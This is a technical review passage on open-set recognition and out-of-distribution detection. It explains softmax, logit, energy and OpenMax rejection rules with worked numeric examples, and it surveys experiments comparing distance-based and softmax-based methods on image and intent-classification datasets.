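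Part of the error arose because the features contained the necessary information but mixed it with many irrelevant directions. When Li and colleagues used unknown images to choose how many directions to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unknowns made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what the unknowns will be.

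Larger networks and broader training data reduce the overlap, because the network learns more features than the known classes alone require. But the improvement was slow on unknown images that resemble the ImageNet classes. The linear classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the largest network Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on a vast collection of internet images.

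## How softmax-based rejection works, and how OpenMax adds distance to it

The simplest alternative to a centre and a radius uses only the probabilities that a classifier already computes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a confidence score:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

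The classifier rejects an input if its MSP is below a threshold, and otherwise assigns it to the most probable class. Logits of 3 for "lost card" and 1 for "balance" give an MSP of 0.88, so a threshold of 0.8 accepts the message and a threshold of 0.9 rejects it. A developer can set the threshold the same way as a radius, for example at the value that 95% of held-out known examples exceed. Like a radius, a threshold set this way controls false rejections but not false acceptances.

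The maximum softmax probability (MSP) does not reliably measure how likely a prediction is to be correct. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average MSP was 91%. A threshold can still work if known inputs usually score even higher, which Hendrycks and Gimpel found was often the case.

### Softmax uses only the gaps between logits

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Logits of (5, 1) and (105, 101) both give an MSP of 0.982. With two classes, only the gap matters:

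$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|z_1 - z_2|}}$$

A threshold of 0.95 therefore accepts every input whose logits differ by at least 2.94. The logits are linear functions of the feature vector, so in a two-dimensional feature space the rejected inputs form a strip along the border between the classes. The classifier accepts everything on either side of the strip, however far away. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) describes this as rejecting uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

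The MSP also depends on the number of known classes. If one logit is 4 and all the others are 0, the MSP is 0.98 with two classes and 0.36 with 100. A threshold that works for a small classifier may therefore need changing when its developers add classes. Bendale and Boult raised this problem in their earlier paper on adding classes over time.

### Confidence can grow with distance

Suppose a network has a single feature $x$ and two logits, $x$ and $-x$. The examples of the first class lie around $x = 2$, inside a ball with centre 2 and radius 1.

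| $x$ | MSP | MSP threshold of 0.85 | Ball from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | rejected | rejected |
| 1 | 0.881 | accepted | accepted |
| 2 | 0.982 | accepted | accepted |
| 20 | almost 1 | accepted | rejected |

The input at 20 is 18 units from the class centre and gets the highest confidence in the table. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help, because it would reject the known examples before this one.

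In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this happens in a large family of networks. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to the multiplier, and for almost every starting input the MSP approaches 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes have the same linear weights in a region.

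Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and can't be multiplied indefinitely. It still rules out a general guarantee that distant inputs get low confidence.

A ball in feature space excludes these extreme inputs. The logits are a linear function of the feature vector, so the gaps between them can grow without limit only if the feature vector's length does too, which eventually puts it outside any ball of finite radius. This protection disappears if the classifier scales feature vectors to length 1 before measuring distances.

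Softmax's high confidence far from the training data comes from logits that keep growing with distance. Hein and colleagues also studied networks whose logits are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from the data, all of these logits approach zero, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$ and a threshold rejects the input.

Softmax also rejects some unknown inputs that balls accept. In the earlier example of two classes spread along the axes, both balls contained an unknown message at (6, 6). If the logits are the two coordinates, that message has an MSP of 0.5, while every known message has an MSP of at least 0.88.

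Neither method can reject an unknown input whose feature vector lies in the middle of a known cluster. At $x = 2$, the distance to the ball's centre is zero and the MSP is 0.982, whatever the input's true class. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) likewise point out that all methods that only process the output of a trained network can't undo an overlap in the network's features.

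### A softmax over distances is a linear classifier

It might seem that computing the probabilities from distances would combine the advantages of both methods. A classifier could use the negative squared distance to each class centre as that class's logit:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{-\|x-\mu_k\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x-\mu_j\|^2}}$$

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), which uses this formula to learn classes from a handful of examples, shows what becomes of the distances. Expanding the square gives

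$$-\|x-\mu_k\|^2 = -\|x\|^2 + 2\mu_k^\top x - \|\mu_k\|^2$$

The term $-\|x\|^2$ is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. What remains is

$$z_k = w_k^\top x + b_k, \qquad w_k = 2\mu_k, \quad b_k = -\|\mu_k\|^2$$

These are the logits of an ordinary linear classifier. The cancelled term was the only one that made all the scores fall as $x$ moved away from the data.

With the balance centre at (0, 0) and the lost-card centre at (10, 0), the effect is easy to see:

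| Input | Squared distance to "lost card" | Squared distance to "balance" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| (10, 500) | 250,000 | 250,100 | 100 |
| (1000, 0) | 980,100 | 1,000,000 | 19,900 |

The second input is 500 units from the lost-card centre but gets the same probability as the centre. The third gets a higher probability.

These probabilities are correct if the input is assumed to belong to one of the known classes. *Distance-Ratio-Based Formulation for Metric Learning* (2022) notes that the softmax formula follows from assuming that each class has a normal distribution. The one-feature example fits this description if the two classes are equally common, have centres at 2 and −2, and each have a variance of 2. Bayes' rule then gives exactly the probabilities that softmax produces from logits of $x$ and $-x$. At $x = 20$, the density of the first class is $e^{-81}$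 times its peak, and that of the second is $e^{-121}$ times its peak. The first class is overwhelmingly more likely if the input must belong to one of the two, but both densities are practically zero, which is good evidence that the input belongs to neither.

Leaving the distances unsquared removes less information, but softmax still accepts some points far from both centres. The difference between the distances to two centres can't exceed the distance between the centres, so the probability no longer climbs towards 1. Far to the side, at (10, 500), the two distances are almost equal and the MSP falls to about 0.52. Along the line through the centres, however, the difference stays at 10 out to (1000, 0) and beyond. The acceptance region is the inside of a hyperbola, which is still unbounded.

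### Maximum logit and energy

A developer can keep some of the information that softmax removes by setting the threshold on the logits. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) reject inputs whose maximum logit, $\max_k z_k$, is low. They were concerned about classifiers with many similar classes. For example, a clear photograph of a dog may get high logits for two similar breeds. Softmax then splits the probability between them, so a threshold on the maximum probability can reject a familiar kind of image even though its maximum logit is high.

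In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), Vaze, Han and colleagues give a different reason for using logits instead of softmax probabilities. In some networks, unknown images produce shorter feature vectors than known ones. Their logits then tend to be smaller too, but softmax removes much of this difference.

The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy, in its simplest form, as

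$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and accept an input if $-E(x)$ is above a threshold chosen from known examples. The negative energy is always at least the maximum logit and at most $\log K$ above it. The three scores are closely related:

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = \max_k z_k - \bigl(-E(x)\bigr)$$

Known inputs tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher negative energy than unknown ones. The logarithm of MSP is the maximum logit minus the negative energy, so much of the difference between known and unknown inputs can cancel. Liu, Owens and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on the CIFAR-10 classes. A CIFAR-10 image had an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number had 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

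| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 0.982 | 5 | 5.02 |
| (105, 101) | 0.982 | 105 | 105.02 |
| (−3, −7) | 0.982 | −3 | −2.98 |
| (5, 5) | 0.5 | 5 | 5.69 |

Both scores reward large logits, so neither gives a bounded acceptance region. In the one-feature example, the maximum logit is 2 at the class centre and 20 at $x = 20$. The algebra of the last section shows why. If the logits come from squared distances by the linear formula, then

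$$-E(x) = \|x\|^2 + \log \sum_k e^{-\|x-\mu_k\|^2}$$

The second term is a smooth version of the distance to the nearest centre, and a threshold on it alone would give a bounded region. Adding the squared length of the feature vector makes the region unbounded. At (1000, 0), the second term is −980,100, but the negative energy is 19,900, compared with 100 at the lost-card centre.

Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that energy, unlike MSP, is aligned with how likely an input is under the training data. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes its energy by that amount but leaves its cross-entropy loss unchanged. But training tends to raise the correct logit and lower the others, which plausibly explains why known inputs often have a high maximum logit.

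They also propose training the energy directly, using a collection of unrelated images. An extra loss penalises known images with an energy above one limit and unrelated images with an energy below another, higher limit. This fixes the overall energy level, which cross-entropy leaves free, but the result again depends on how well the unrelated images resemble the real unknowns.

Keeping the size of the logits doesn't help in every model. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that maximum concept matching generally separates known from unknown inputs better than the maximum logit. Maximum concept matching is MSP with every logit first divided by a constant, the temperature. Its inventors designed it for models that compare an image with class names by cosine similarity, whose logits contain no information about feature length. Claros-Olivares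 and Brockmeier likewise trace differences between MSP and the maximum logit to the arrangement of a network's features.

### A separate yes-or-no decision for each class

*DOC* (2017), a method for classifying documents, replaces softmax with one sigmoid per class:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

Each sigmoid is trained to separate documents of its class from those of all other known classes, which serve as negative examples. The outputs needn't add up to one, so they can all be low. DOC rejects a document if every output $s_k$ is below the threshold $t_k$ for its class, and otherwise picks the class with the highest output.

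Unlike softmax, DOC gives different outputs when all the logits shift by the same amount. A document with logits of (5, 1) gets sigmoids of 0.99 and 0.73, while one with logits of (−3, −7) gets 0.05 and 0.001, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts the first document and rejects the second.

DOC can also fit the thresholds to the training data. For each class, it takes the outputs $s$ of the class's own examples and adds a mirror image $2 - s$ for each, which makes the values symmetric around 1. It then computes their standard deviation $\sigma$ and sets the threshold to $1 - 3\sigma$ or 0.5, whichever is higher. A class with a $\sigma$ of 0.1 gets a threshold of 0.7. This is the three-sigma rule again, applied to outputs instead of distances. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018) reports that fitted thresholds reject unknowns much better than a fixed threshold of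 0.5 but may worsen the classification of known classes.

Each class's acceptance region is still a half-space in feature space, because $s_k \ge t_k$ means that a linear function of the features is large enough. In the one-feature example, the sigmoid of the first class is 0.88 at $x = 2$ and almost 1 at $x = 20$.

### How OpenMax works

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, adds a distance check to a network already trained with ordinary softmax. They particularly wanted it to reject fooling images, which are unrecognisable artificial patterns that get a softmax probability near 1.

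OpenMax treats the logits as a vector, called the activation vector, and measures distances between such vectors. The centre of each class is its mean activation vector, averaged over the training examples of that class that the network classified correctly. The idea is that a real image of a hammerhead shark also produces fairly high logits for other sharks and large fish, while a fooling image may raise the hammerhead logit without reproducing the rest of the pattern.

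OpenMax next computes the distances of those same training examples from their class centre and keeps only the largest ones, 20 per class in the original experiments. It fits a Weibull distribution to them, a flexible curve that extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, recommends for this purpose. The fitted curve turns a distance $d$ from the centre of class $k$ into a probability of being an outlier:

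$$F_k(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau_k}{\lambda_k}\right)^{\kappa_k}} \quad \text{for } d > \tau_k, \text{ and 0 otherwise}$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the distance at which the curve starts to rise, $\lambda_k$ sets its scale and $\kappa_k$ sets its shape. With $\tau_k = 1$, $\lambda_k = 2$ and $\kappa_k = 2$, the outlier probability is 0.22 at a distance of 2, 0.63 at 3 and 0.98 at 5. A percentile radius would instead switch from accepting to rejecting at a single distance.

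Bendale and Boult considered setting a threshold on $F_k$ directly, but thought it hard to calibrate without knowing the unknowns. OpenMax uses $F_k$ to adjust the logits. It ranks the classes by logit and revises the top $\alpha$ of them. The class in place $i$ gets the weight

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, F_i(d_i)$$

so the highest-ranked class can lose the largest share of its logit. The amounts removed become the logit of a new unknown class:

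$$\hat v_i = \omega_i v_i, \qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_i (1-\omega_i)\, v_i$$

Softmax then turns these values, including $\hat v_0$, into probabilities. OpenMax rejects an input if the unknown class is the most probable, or if the highest probability is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. Bendale and Boult keep this second check because an unknown class related to a known one can produce a similar but weaker pattern of logits.

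The printed algorithm has $e^{-(\dots)}$ in place of $F_i$, which would penalise inputs near the centre instead of distant ones. The accompanying text and *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) both describe the Weibull probability used here.

### OpenMax with numbers

Suppose the banking assistant has three intents, "lost card", "balance" and "transfer", with mean activation vectors of (10, 2, 0), (2, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). All three intents use the Weibull curve above, and $\alpha = 3$, so the rank factors are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Message A is an ordinary report of a lost card, and message B comes from an unknown class.

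| Step | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (9, 3, 0) | (16, 8, 9) |
| Softmax probability of "lost card" | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Distance to the lost-card mean | 1.4 | 12.4 |
| Outlier probability for "lost card" | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Weight of "lost card" | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Revised logits | (8.7, 2.0, 0) | (5.3, 8.0, 6.0) |
| Logit of the unknown class | 1.3 | 13.7 |
| Probability of the unknown class | 0.001 | 0.996 |

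Softmax alone gives message B slightly higher confidence than message A. OpenMax accepts A but rejects B, because B's pattern of logits is far from that of a typical lost-card message. For B, OpenMax reduces the "lost card" logit by two thirds, or 10.7, and the second-place "transfer" logit by 3.

With only two intents and positive logits, the distance check could never make the unknown class the most probable. The top class would keep at least half its logit and the second would lose none of its logit, so the unknown class could at best tie with the top class.

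### Negative logits break the guarantee

Bendale and Boult state a theorem that OpenMax limits open space risk, measured in the space of activation vectors. The proof relies on their earlier result about weighted sums, which requires that no weight is negative. But OpenMax uses logits as weights, and logits can be negative. Shrinking a negative logit towards zero raises it, and the amount removed, which is negative, is added to the unknown class's score and lowers it.

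In the example, OpenMax can accept an input whose outlier probability is 1 for every class. An input with logits of (30, −50, −50) has this outlier probability and is 75 units from the lost-card mean. OpenMax lowers the "lost card" logit from 30 to 10. The unknown class gains the 20 removed from "lost card" but loses 16.7 through the second-ranked class, so its logit is 3.3. OpenMax therefore accepts the input as "lost card" with a probability of 0.999, and doubling all the logits raises that probability further.

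The flaw probably mattered little in the original experiments, which revised the logits of only the top 10 of 1,000 ImageNet classes, because those logits are likely to be positive. It is more serious for a classifier with few classes.

OpenMax also accepts unknown inputs that closely resemble a known class. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, OpenMax labels a photograph of a subway train, which is an unknown class, as "streetcar". Softmax gave that label a probability of 0.52, and OpenMax raised it to 0.64.

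### Choosing the settings

OpenMax users have to choose the number of distances in the Weibull fit (the tail size), the number $\alpha$ of classes whose scores are revised, the threshold $\varepsilon$ and the distance measure. A larger tail size made the original system reject more unknown and fooling images, but tail sizes above 20 also made it reject too many known images. Performance improved as $\alpha$ rose to 10 and then levelled off. Bendale and Boult combined Euclidean and cosine distance because cosine distance alone doesn't limit the region accepted as known.

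A small tail makes the fit sensitive to outliers. With a tail size of 3, the fit would use only the three largest "lost card" distances from the earlier example, 1.7, 1.8 and 4.0, so the doubtful message at 4.0 would be a third of the data. Using only correctly classified examples removes some mislabelled ones, but not a genuine message with unusual wording.

Known examples are enough to fit the Weibull curves, but choosing some of the settings also requires unknown examples. Bendale and Boult suggest testing combinations of settings on training images plus a sample of unknown images, and keeping the combination with the best F-measure. They describe this as a basic calibration of sensitivity, because nobody can tune a threshold for every possible unknown.

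Bisgin and colleagues followed a similar procedure on three ImageNet tests. They measure cosine distances between feature vectors rather than between logits, and multiply the training distances by a constant before fitting the curve. For each trained network, they tried 96 combinations of tail size, multiplier and $\alpha$, using validation images from known classes and from extra classes set aside as examples of unknowns. The best tail size ranged from 250 to 1,000 and the best $\alpha$ from 2 to 10, with no clear pattern, so they conclude that every new dataset or application needs its own tuning.

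The best multiplier was always between 1.5 and 2.3 because, according to Bisgin and colleagues, the training distances had to be increased to fit the validation and test data.

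## Experiments comparing distance-based and softmax-based rejection

Published experiments comparing distance-based and softmax-based rejection have produced conflicting results. On text, classifiers with a boundary around each class have beaten a softmax threshold by wide margins. On images, scores taken from an ordinary classifier's logits have often matched or beaten distances to class centres. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers trained the networks, set the thresholds and chose the unknown inputs.

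### Ten methods on three text datasets

Zou and colleagues ran ten methods on one platform, all with BERT as the language model. The table gives macro F1 for six of them, averaged over tests in which 25%, 50% and 75% of the classes were known.

| Method | BANKING | OOS | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.6 | 71.2 | 58.9 |
| OpenMax | 71.8 | 73.2 | 65.0 |
| DOC (one sigmoid per class) | 76.4 | 82.1 | 63.0 |
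| KNNCL (nearest neighbours) | 80.2 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| ADB (balls) | 80.0 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| EliDecide (ellipsoids) | 82.8 | 87.8 | 86.5 |

KNNCL trains the features by pulling each example towards its nearest neighbours of the same class. It then rejects inputs by their local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how densely training examples surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours.

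ADB beat MSP by 12 to 25 points. Both methods train BERT with an ordinary softmax loss, so the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the rejection rule. But the two rules differ in how they set the threshold as well as in the score they use. ADB learns a radius for each class from the training data, while Zou and colleagues gave MSP a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every dataset and number of classes.

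### How much of the gap comes from the threshold

On StackOverflow, the threshold of 0.5 rejected almost nothing. MSP's accuracy was 27.7%, 49.5% and 70.0% in the three settings. A classifier that labels every known message correctly and rejects nothing would score about 25%, 50% and 75%, because those are the shares of known messages in the test. With a quarter of the classes known, MSP must have accepted at least nine in ten unknown messages, unless it got more than a fifth of the known ones wrong.

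The same threshold was stricter on OOS, where MSP's accuracy of 53% implies that it rejected roughly two fifths of the unknown messages. The number of known classes may partly explain this, since softmax probabilities tend to be lower when there are more classes. OOS had 38 known intents and StackOverflow had five known classes, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

A bad threshold can easily cost as much as ADB's lead over MSP. In a separate test on OOS, Zou and colleagues varied LOF's contamination setting, which is the share of training examples it treats as outliers and therefore determines its threshold. The macro F1 was:

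| Contamination | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 86.2 |
| 0.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| 0.2 | 74.7 | 74.0 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 67.4 |

Raising the setting from 0.05 to 0.3 lowered the result by 16 to 19 points, more than ADB's average lead of 13 points over MSP on this dataset. At its best setting, LOF matched ADB on average.

DOC fits its thresholds to the training data, and its results provide some evidence that a better threshold would have helped the softmax classifier. On OOS, DOC came within 2.5 points of ADB without measuring distances, but on StackOverflow it was 21 points behind. Its thresholds may have been too low there as well, or its scores may have separated known from unknown messages poorly. It isn't possible to tell which from macro F1.

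The text results show that adaptive decision boundaries (ADB) work much better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) with an arbitrary threshold, but not how much better distance is as a score. A direct test would set the softmax threshold and the radii to accept the same share of held-out known messages, then compare how many unknown messages each method accepts.

### The gap shrinks when there are fewer unknowns

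ADB's lead also depends heavily on the share of known classes. The table gives its macro F1 minus that of three other methods.

| ADB compared with | Dataset | 25% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | BANKING | +22.5 | +2.5 |
| MSP | OOS | +27.8 | +4.5 |
| MSP | StackOverflow | +42.1 | +9.9 |
| DOC | BANKING | +11.1 | −1.2 |
| DOC | OOS | +6.9 | −0.7 |
| DOC | StackOverflow | +34.4 | +8.0 |
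| KNNCL | BANKING | −4.1 | +3.4 |
| KNNCL | OOS | −2.9 | +3.8 |
| KNNCL | StackOverflow | +2.7 | −1.0 |

DOC beat ADB on two of the three datasets when three quarters of the classes were known. On BANKING it scored 86.78, almost the same as EliDecide's 86.80. A lenient classifier loses little in this setting because it has few unknown messages to accept.

KNNCL shows the opposite pattern on BANKING and OOS, beating ADB when most messages were unknown and losing to it when most were known. This would be expected of a stricter classifier, and KNNCL's contamination setting of 0.05 deliberately puts 5% of the training examples outside the boundary. As in the coverage experiment, the better choice seems to depend on how common unknowns are, although the number of classes and the training data also change between settings.

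### A language model that answers "unknown"

A large language model can also classify messages directly. Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a list of the known banking intents and asked it to pick one or answer "unknown". They also fine-tuned it on examples of the known intents, and in a third version used its internal features with EliDecide's ellipsoids. These are the results on BANKING:

| Method | F1, 25% known | Accuracy, 25% known | F1, 75% known | Accuracy, 75% known |
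|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, direct answer | 38.0 | 23.6 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3 fine-tuned, direct answer | 45.1 | 26.0 | 78.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 fine-tuned, ellipsoids | 73.8 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 73.7 |
| BERT, ellipsoids | 77.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 82.0 |

With a quarter of the intents known, about a quarter of the test messages were known too, so the fine-tuned model's accuracy of 26.0% suggests that it correctly rejected few unknown messages. All its fine-tuning examples had a known intent as the answer, so fine-tuning didn't teach it when to answer "unknown". Adding five examples to the prompt made hardly any difference after fine-tuning.

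Fitting ellipsoids around the fine-tuned model's features raised its accuracy to 83.7%. The features evidently contained information about unfamiliar intents that the model's direct answers didn't reflect. Without fine-tuning, though, the ellipsoids reached a macro F1 of only 24.8, so the boundary depended on suitable features.

BERT still did better than the larger Llama 3 with the same kind of boundary. Zou and colleagues suggest that the deepest layers of a large model may make unknown inputs harder to detect. They also reused BERT's boundary settings, which may not suit Llama 3's features.

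Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, so its direct answers are a poor guide to those of the much stronger models of 2026. Zou and colleagues also used the model's answers without setting a threshold on their probability, so the test doesn't compare distances with the model's confidence.

### An undertrained softmax baseline

On images, distance-based methods once appeared to have a similarly large lead. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported an AUROC of 76.0% on TinyImageNet for class anchor clustering (CAC), which trains a network to cluster each class around a fixed centre. The softmax baseline scored 57.7%, and OpenMax, which measures distances but uses a network trained in the ordinary way, scored 57.6%.

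Vaze and colleagues traced that baseline to an earlier paper, whose public code trained the network for only 30 epochs (passes through the training data), while Miller and colleagues had trained CAC until it stopped improving. With 100 epochs, ordinary softmax training reached 68.9%, closing about three fifths of the gap to CAC.

They then improved the ordinary classifier with standard techniques from image recognition. On TinyImageNet, the accuracy on known classes and the AUROC rose together:

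| Training and score | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, MSP | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Same network, maximum logit | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, gradually falling learning rate | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger random distortions of the images | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Slow start and label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |

Every row after the first uses the maximum logit. Most of the last improvement comes from label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability below 1.

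The same approach worked on the other standard image tests. These are the AUROCs of the old baseline, CAC and the retrained classifier:

| Data | MSP, old baseline | CAC | MSP, retrained | Maximum logit, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 94.1 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 87.7 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
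| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 76.0 | 82.7 | 83.0 |

Better training raised the AUROC of MSP by an average of 13.9 points across the six tests, and switching to the maximum logit added only another 1.7.

The comparison with CAC still isn't fair, because Vaze and colleagues improved the training of the softmax classifier but not of CAC. They did retrain ARPL+CS, a stronger method that also uses distances. It learns a point for each class that represents everything outside that class, so a known input should lie far from the point of its own class. Better training raised its AUROC on TinyImageNet from 78.2 to 82.5. Its average AUROC across all six tests was then within 0.03 points of the maximum logit's.

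This is good evidence that much of the apparent advantage of special open-set training came from comparing it with weak baselines. It is less direct evidence about using a radius around a class centre, since ARPL+CS measures distance from a different kind of point. CAC might also improve with longer training and more varied images.

Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on the standard tests. On ImageNet, the correlation across network types was weaker, at 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. If one method in a comparison uses a more accurate network, an improvement that came from the features can therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of the rejection rule.

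### Class centres and nearest neighbours on the same features

Keeping the features fixed removes this problem. Sharma and Mourya trained each network once and computed eleven rejection scores from the same feature vectors. These included $U$, the distance to the nearest class centre divided by the mean distance to the other centres, and a nearest-neighbour score based on an input's 50 nearest training examples.

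Nearest-neighbour scores don't require each class to have a single centre. In the earlier example, "lost card" messages formed two clusters of radius 1 around (−5, 0) and (5, 0), with a class mean of (0, 0). An unknown message at (0, 0) is at the mean but at least 4 units from every training example. A theft report at (−5, 0) is 5 units from the mean but close to many training examples. Distance to the mean therefore ranks the unknown message as more familiar than the theft report, and distance to the nearest neighbours corrects this order.

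The disadvantage is that the classifier has to keep its training examples and search them for every new input. For all the OOS intents, it stores 15,000 feature vectors instead of 150 centres.

Sharma and Mourya compared the ratio with the best of the eleven scores on features trained to gather around learned centres. These are the AUROCs:

| Data | Best score | AUROC of best score | AUROC of $U$ |
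|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | nearest neighbours | 82.6 | 63.9 |
| CIFAR+50 | MSP | 81.7 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | nearest neighbours | 70.4 | 51.8 |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | MSP | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | $U$ | 82.0 | 82.0 |

On CIFAR-100 the ratio was barely better than guessing, although the same features contained information that the nearest-neighbour score could use. Comparing one score with the best of eleven exaggerates the difference somewhat, but this alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 19 to 21 points on the CIFAR tests, where most results varied by only one or two points between choices of classes.

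These results are evidence against the ratio more than against distance-based scores in general. A distance-based score was the best of the eleven scores on three of the five datasets. On PathMNIST, the ratio, the plain distance to the nearest centre and the nearest-neighbour score all reached about 82.

Networks with ordinary softmax training scored highest on the natural images. ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the input image before computing the maximum softmax probability, reached 87.1 on CIFAR+10, 86.1 on CIFAR+50 and 72.2 on CIFAR-100. On PathMNIST, the ratio again scored highest, at 85.3, this time computed from the class means of an ordinary softmax-trained network. There was no clear winner on BloodMNIST, where nearest neighbours led MSP by 0.4 points but both results had standard deviations of 9 points or more.

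All these networks compress their inputs to eight features, and the CIFAR-100 test has 80 known classes. Having so few features could hurt scores based on class centres more than other scores. Sharma and Mourya acknowledge that larger networks and feature spaces might change the ranking.

Ray's 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10 show a similar split, with one distance score doing worse than softmax and another doing better. Mean AUROC was 67.9% for plain Mahalanobis distance, 86.7% for softmax and 89.7% for nearest neighbours. Differences in the length of the feature vectors may have contributed to the low Mahalanobis result, since Müller and Hein found that normalising the features often improves the method's performance considerably.

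### Near and far unknowns

Logit-based scores tend to do better when the unknown classes resemble the known ones, while distance-based scores tend to do better when the unknown classes are very different. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores across several image datasets and training methods. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to group the unknown images into near, middle and far sets. For each case, they identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

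On the convolutional networks tested, energy and the maximum logit were most often among the best methods for near unknowns. The best methods for far unknowns included class-typical matching (CTM), which compares the direction of a feature vector with that of each class mean. Setting a threshold on CTM amounts to using a radius with cosine distance. NNGuide, which combines the classifier's confidence with distances to nearest neighbours, was also among the best for far unknowns and did well on several near ones.

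A plausible reason is that a near unknown often has features of two known classes. Its feature vector may lie close to a class centre, but the competing evidence lowers its maximum logit. A far unknown can lie well outside the training data and still have a high logit, because logits can keep growing with distance.

CTM looks like a reasonable choice for this kind of network if a developer has to pick one score without knowing which unknown classes will appear. On ResNet-18 networks held out from the main comparison, always using CTM came closer to the best available result than always using any other score tested, for near, middle and far unknowns.

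The pattern changed on vision transformers pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned. The best scores for middle and far unknowns mostly measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data, which is neither a distance to a class centre nor a softmax probability. No single family of scores dominated for near unknowns.

The results also depended on dataset size. Mahalanobis++, which normalises feature length, beat ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on one type of convolutional network, but was rarely among the best scores on the smaller datasets. On ImageNet it was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other score, while ordinary Mahalanobis distance was best in 6%.

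Vaze and colleagues found related evidence in networks trained on CIFAR-100. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 77.7% when the unknowns were CIFAR-10 images but only 73.5% when they were random noise, which looks nothing like the training images. In another comparison, Mahalanobis distance scored 3.3 points higher than the maximum logit on CIFAR-100, averaged over six sets of fairly different images, but 1.8 points lower on CIFAR-10. They took the Mahalanobis results from other papers, so the two methods may have been tested on different networks.

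How similar the unknown classes are to the known ones can affect the result more than the choice of method. Vaze and colleagues selected easy and hard unknown classes from ImageNet, based on the distance between categories in its hierarchy. The maximum logit scored 78.7 on the easy classes and 72.8 on the hard ones, while a version of ARPL scored 79.3 and 74.0. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by only about 0.6 points.

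### Combining distances with logits

A classifier can also combine distances and logits. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) accept an image if the distances to the class means and the logits both clearly indicate the same class. They use a large pre-trained network for the features and train only a small classifier on top.

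Their method computes two sets of class probabilities. The first, $q$, is a softmax over the inverse distances to the $n$ class means, and the second, $p$, is the ordinary softmax output. The acceptance score is

$$\bigl(1 - \text{JS}(q,p)\bigr)\left(1-\frac{H(q)}{\log_2 n}\right)\left(1-\frac{H(p)}{\log_2 n}\right)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no class in common. $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. The score is therefore high only if both sets concentrate probability on the same class.

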